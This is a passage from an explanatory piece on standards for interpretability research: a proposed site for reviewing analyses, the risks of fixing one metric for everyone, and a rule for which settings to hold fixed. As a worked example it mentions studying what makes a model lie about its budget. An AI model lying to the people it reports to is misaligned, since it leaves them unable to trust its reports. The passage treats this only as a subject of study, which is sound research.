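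The site would give researchers somewhere to publish the settings they tried and dropped. But rewards for reviewing could encourage people to post many trivial comments, and a company could ask its staff to defend its claims. Replications that all used the same default would add little. Outsiders also can't rerun an analysis of a commercial model without access to its activations, so the site would work best for open models.

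Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users or tested the system. They cite earlier standards in biology, medicine and software engineering, but do not measure how much these improved research. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### One standard setting or many

A standards body could require everyone to use the same setting. This would help a regulator compare this year's model with last year's, because a change of metric could not explain a difference between their circuits. It would also take less compute than running hundreds of combinations of settings.

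If a standards body chose one metric for everyone, agreement among analysts would be weak evidence that a claim is right. Suppose two of four defensible metrics support "early layers" and the other two support "late layers". Every analyst could report the same answer because of which metric the body chose. Other settings would still cause disagreement, as Mahale found after holding the metric constant.

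Reporting the results for every combination of settings would show that the results disagree, but could leave a manager with no usable answer. It could also exaggerate the disagreement by mixing settings used for different questions, such as zero ablation and mean ablation.

A better rule would fix the settings that define the question and vary the ones that only affect how well the analyst answers it. If a company wants to know what makes a model lie specifically about its budget, it should state which contrasting prompts it used and keep to them. It could then vary the sample of prompts, the approximation and the cut-off, and report how often the claim still holds. For comparisons between models, it could add one result under a standard setting. Analysts would still disagree about which settings define the question, but they would have to give their reasons.
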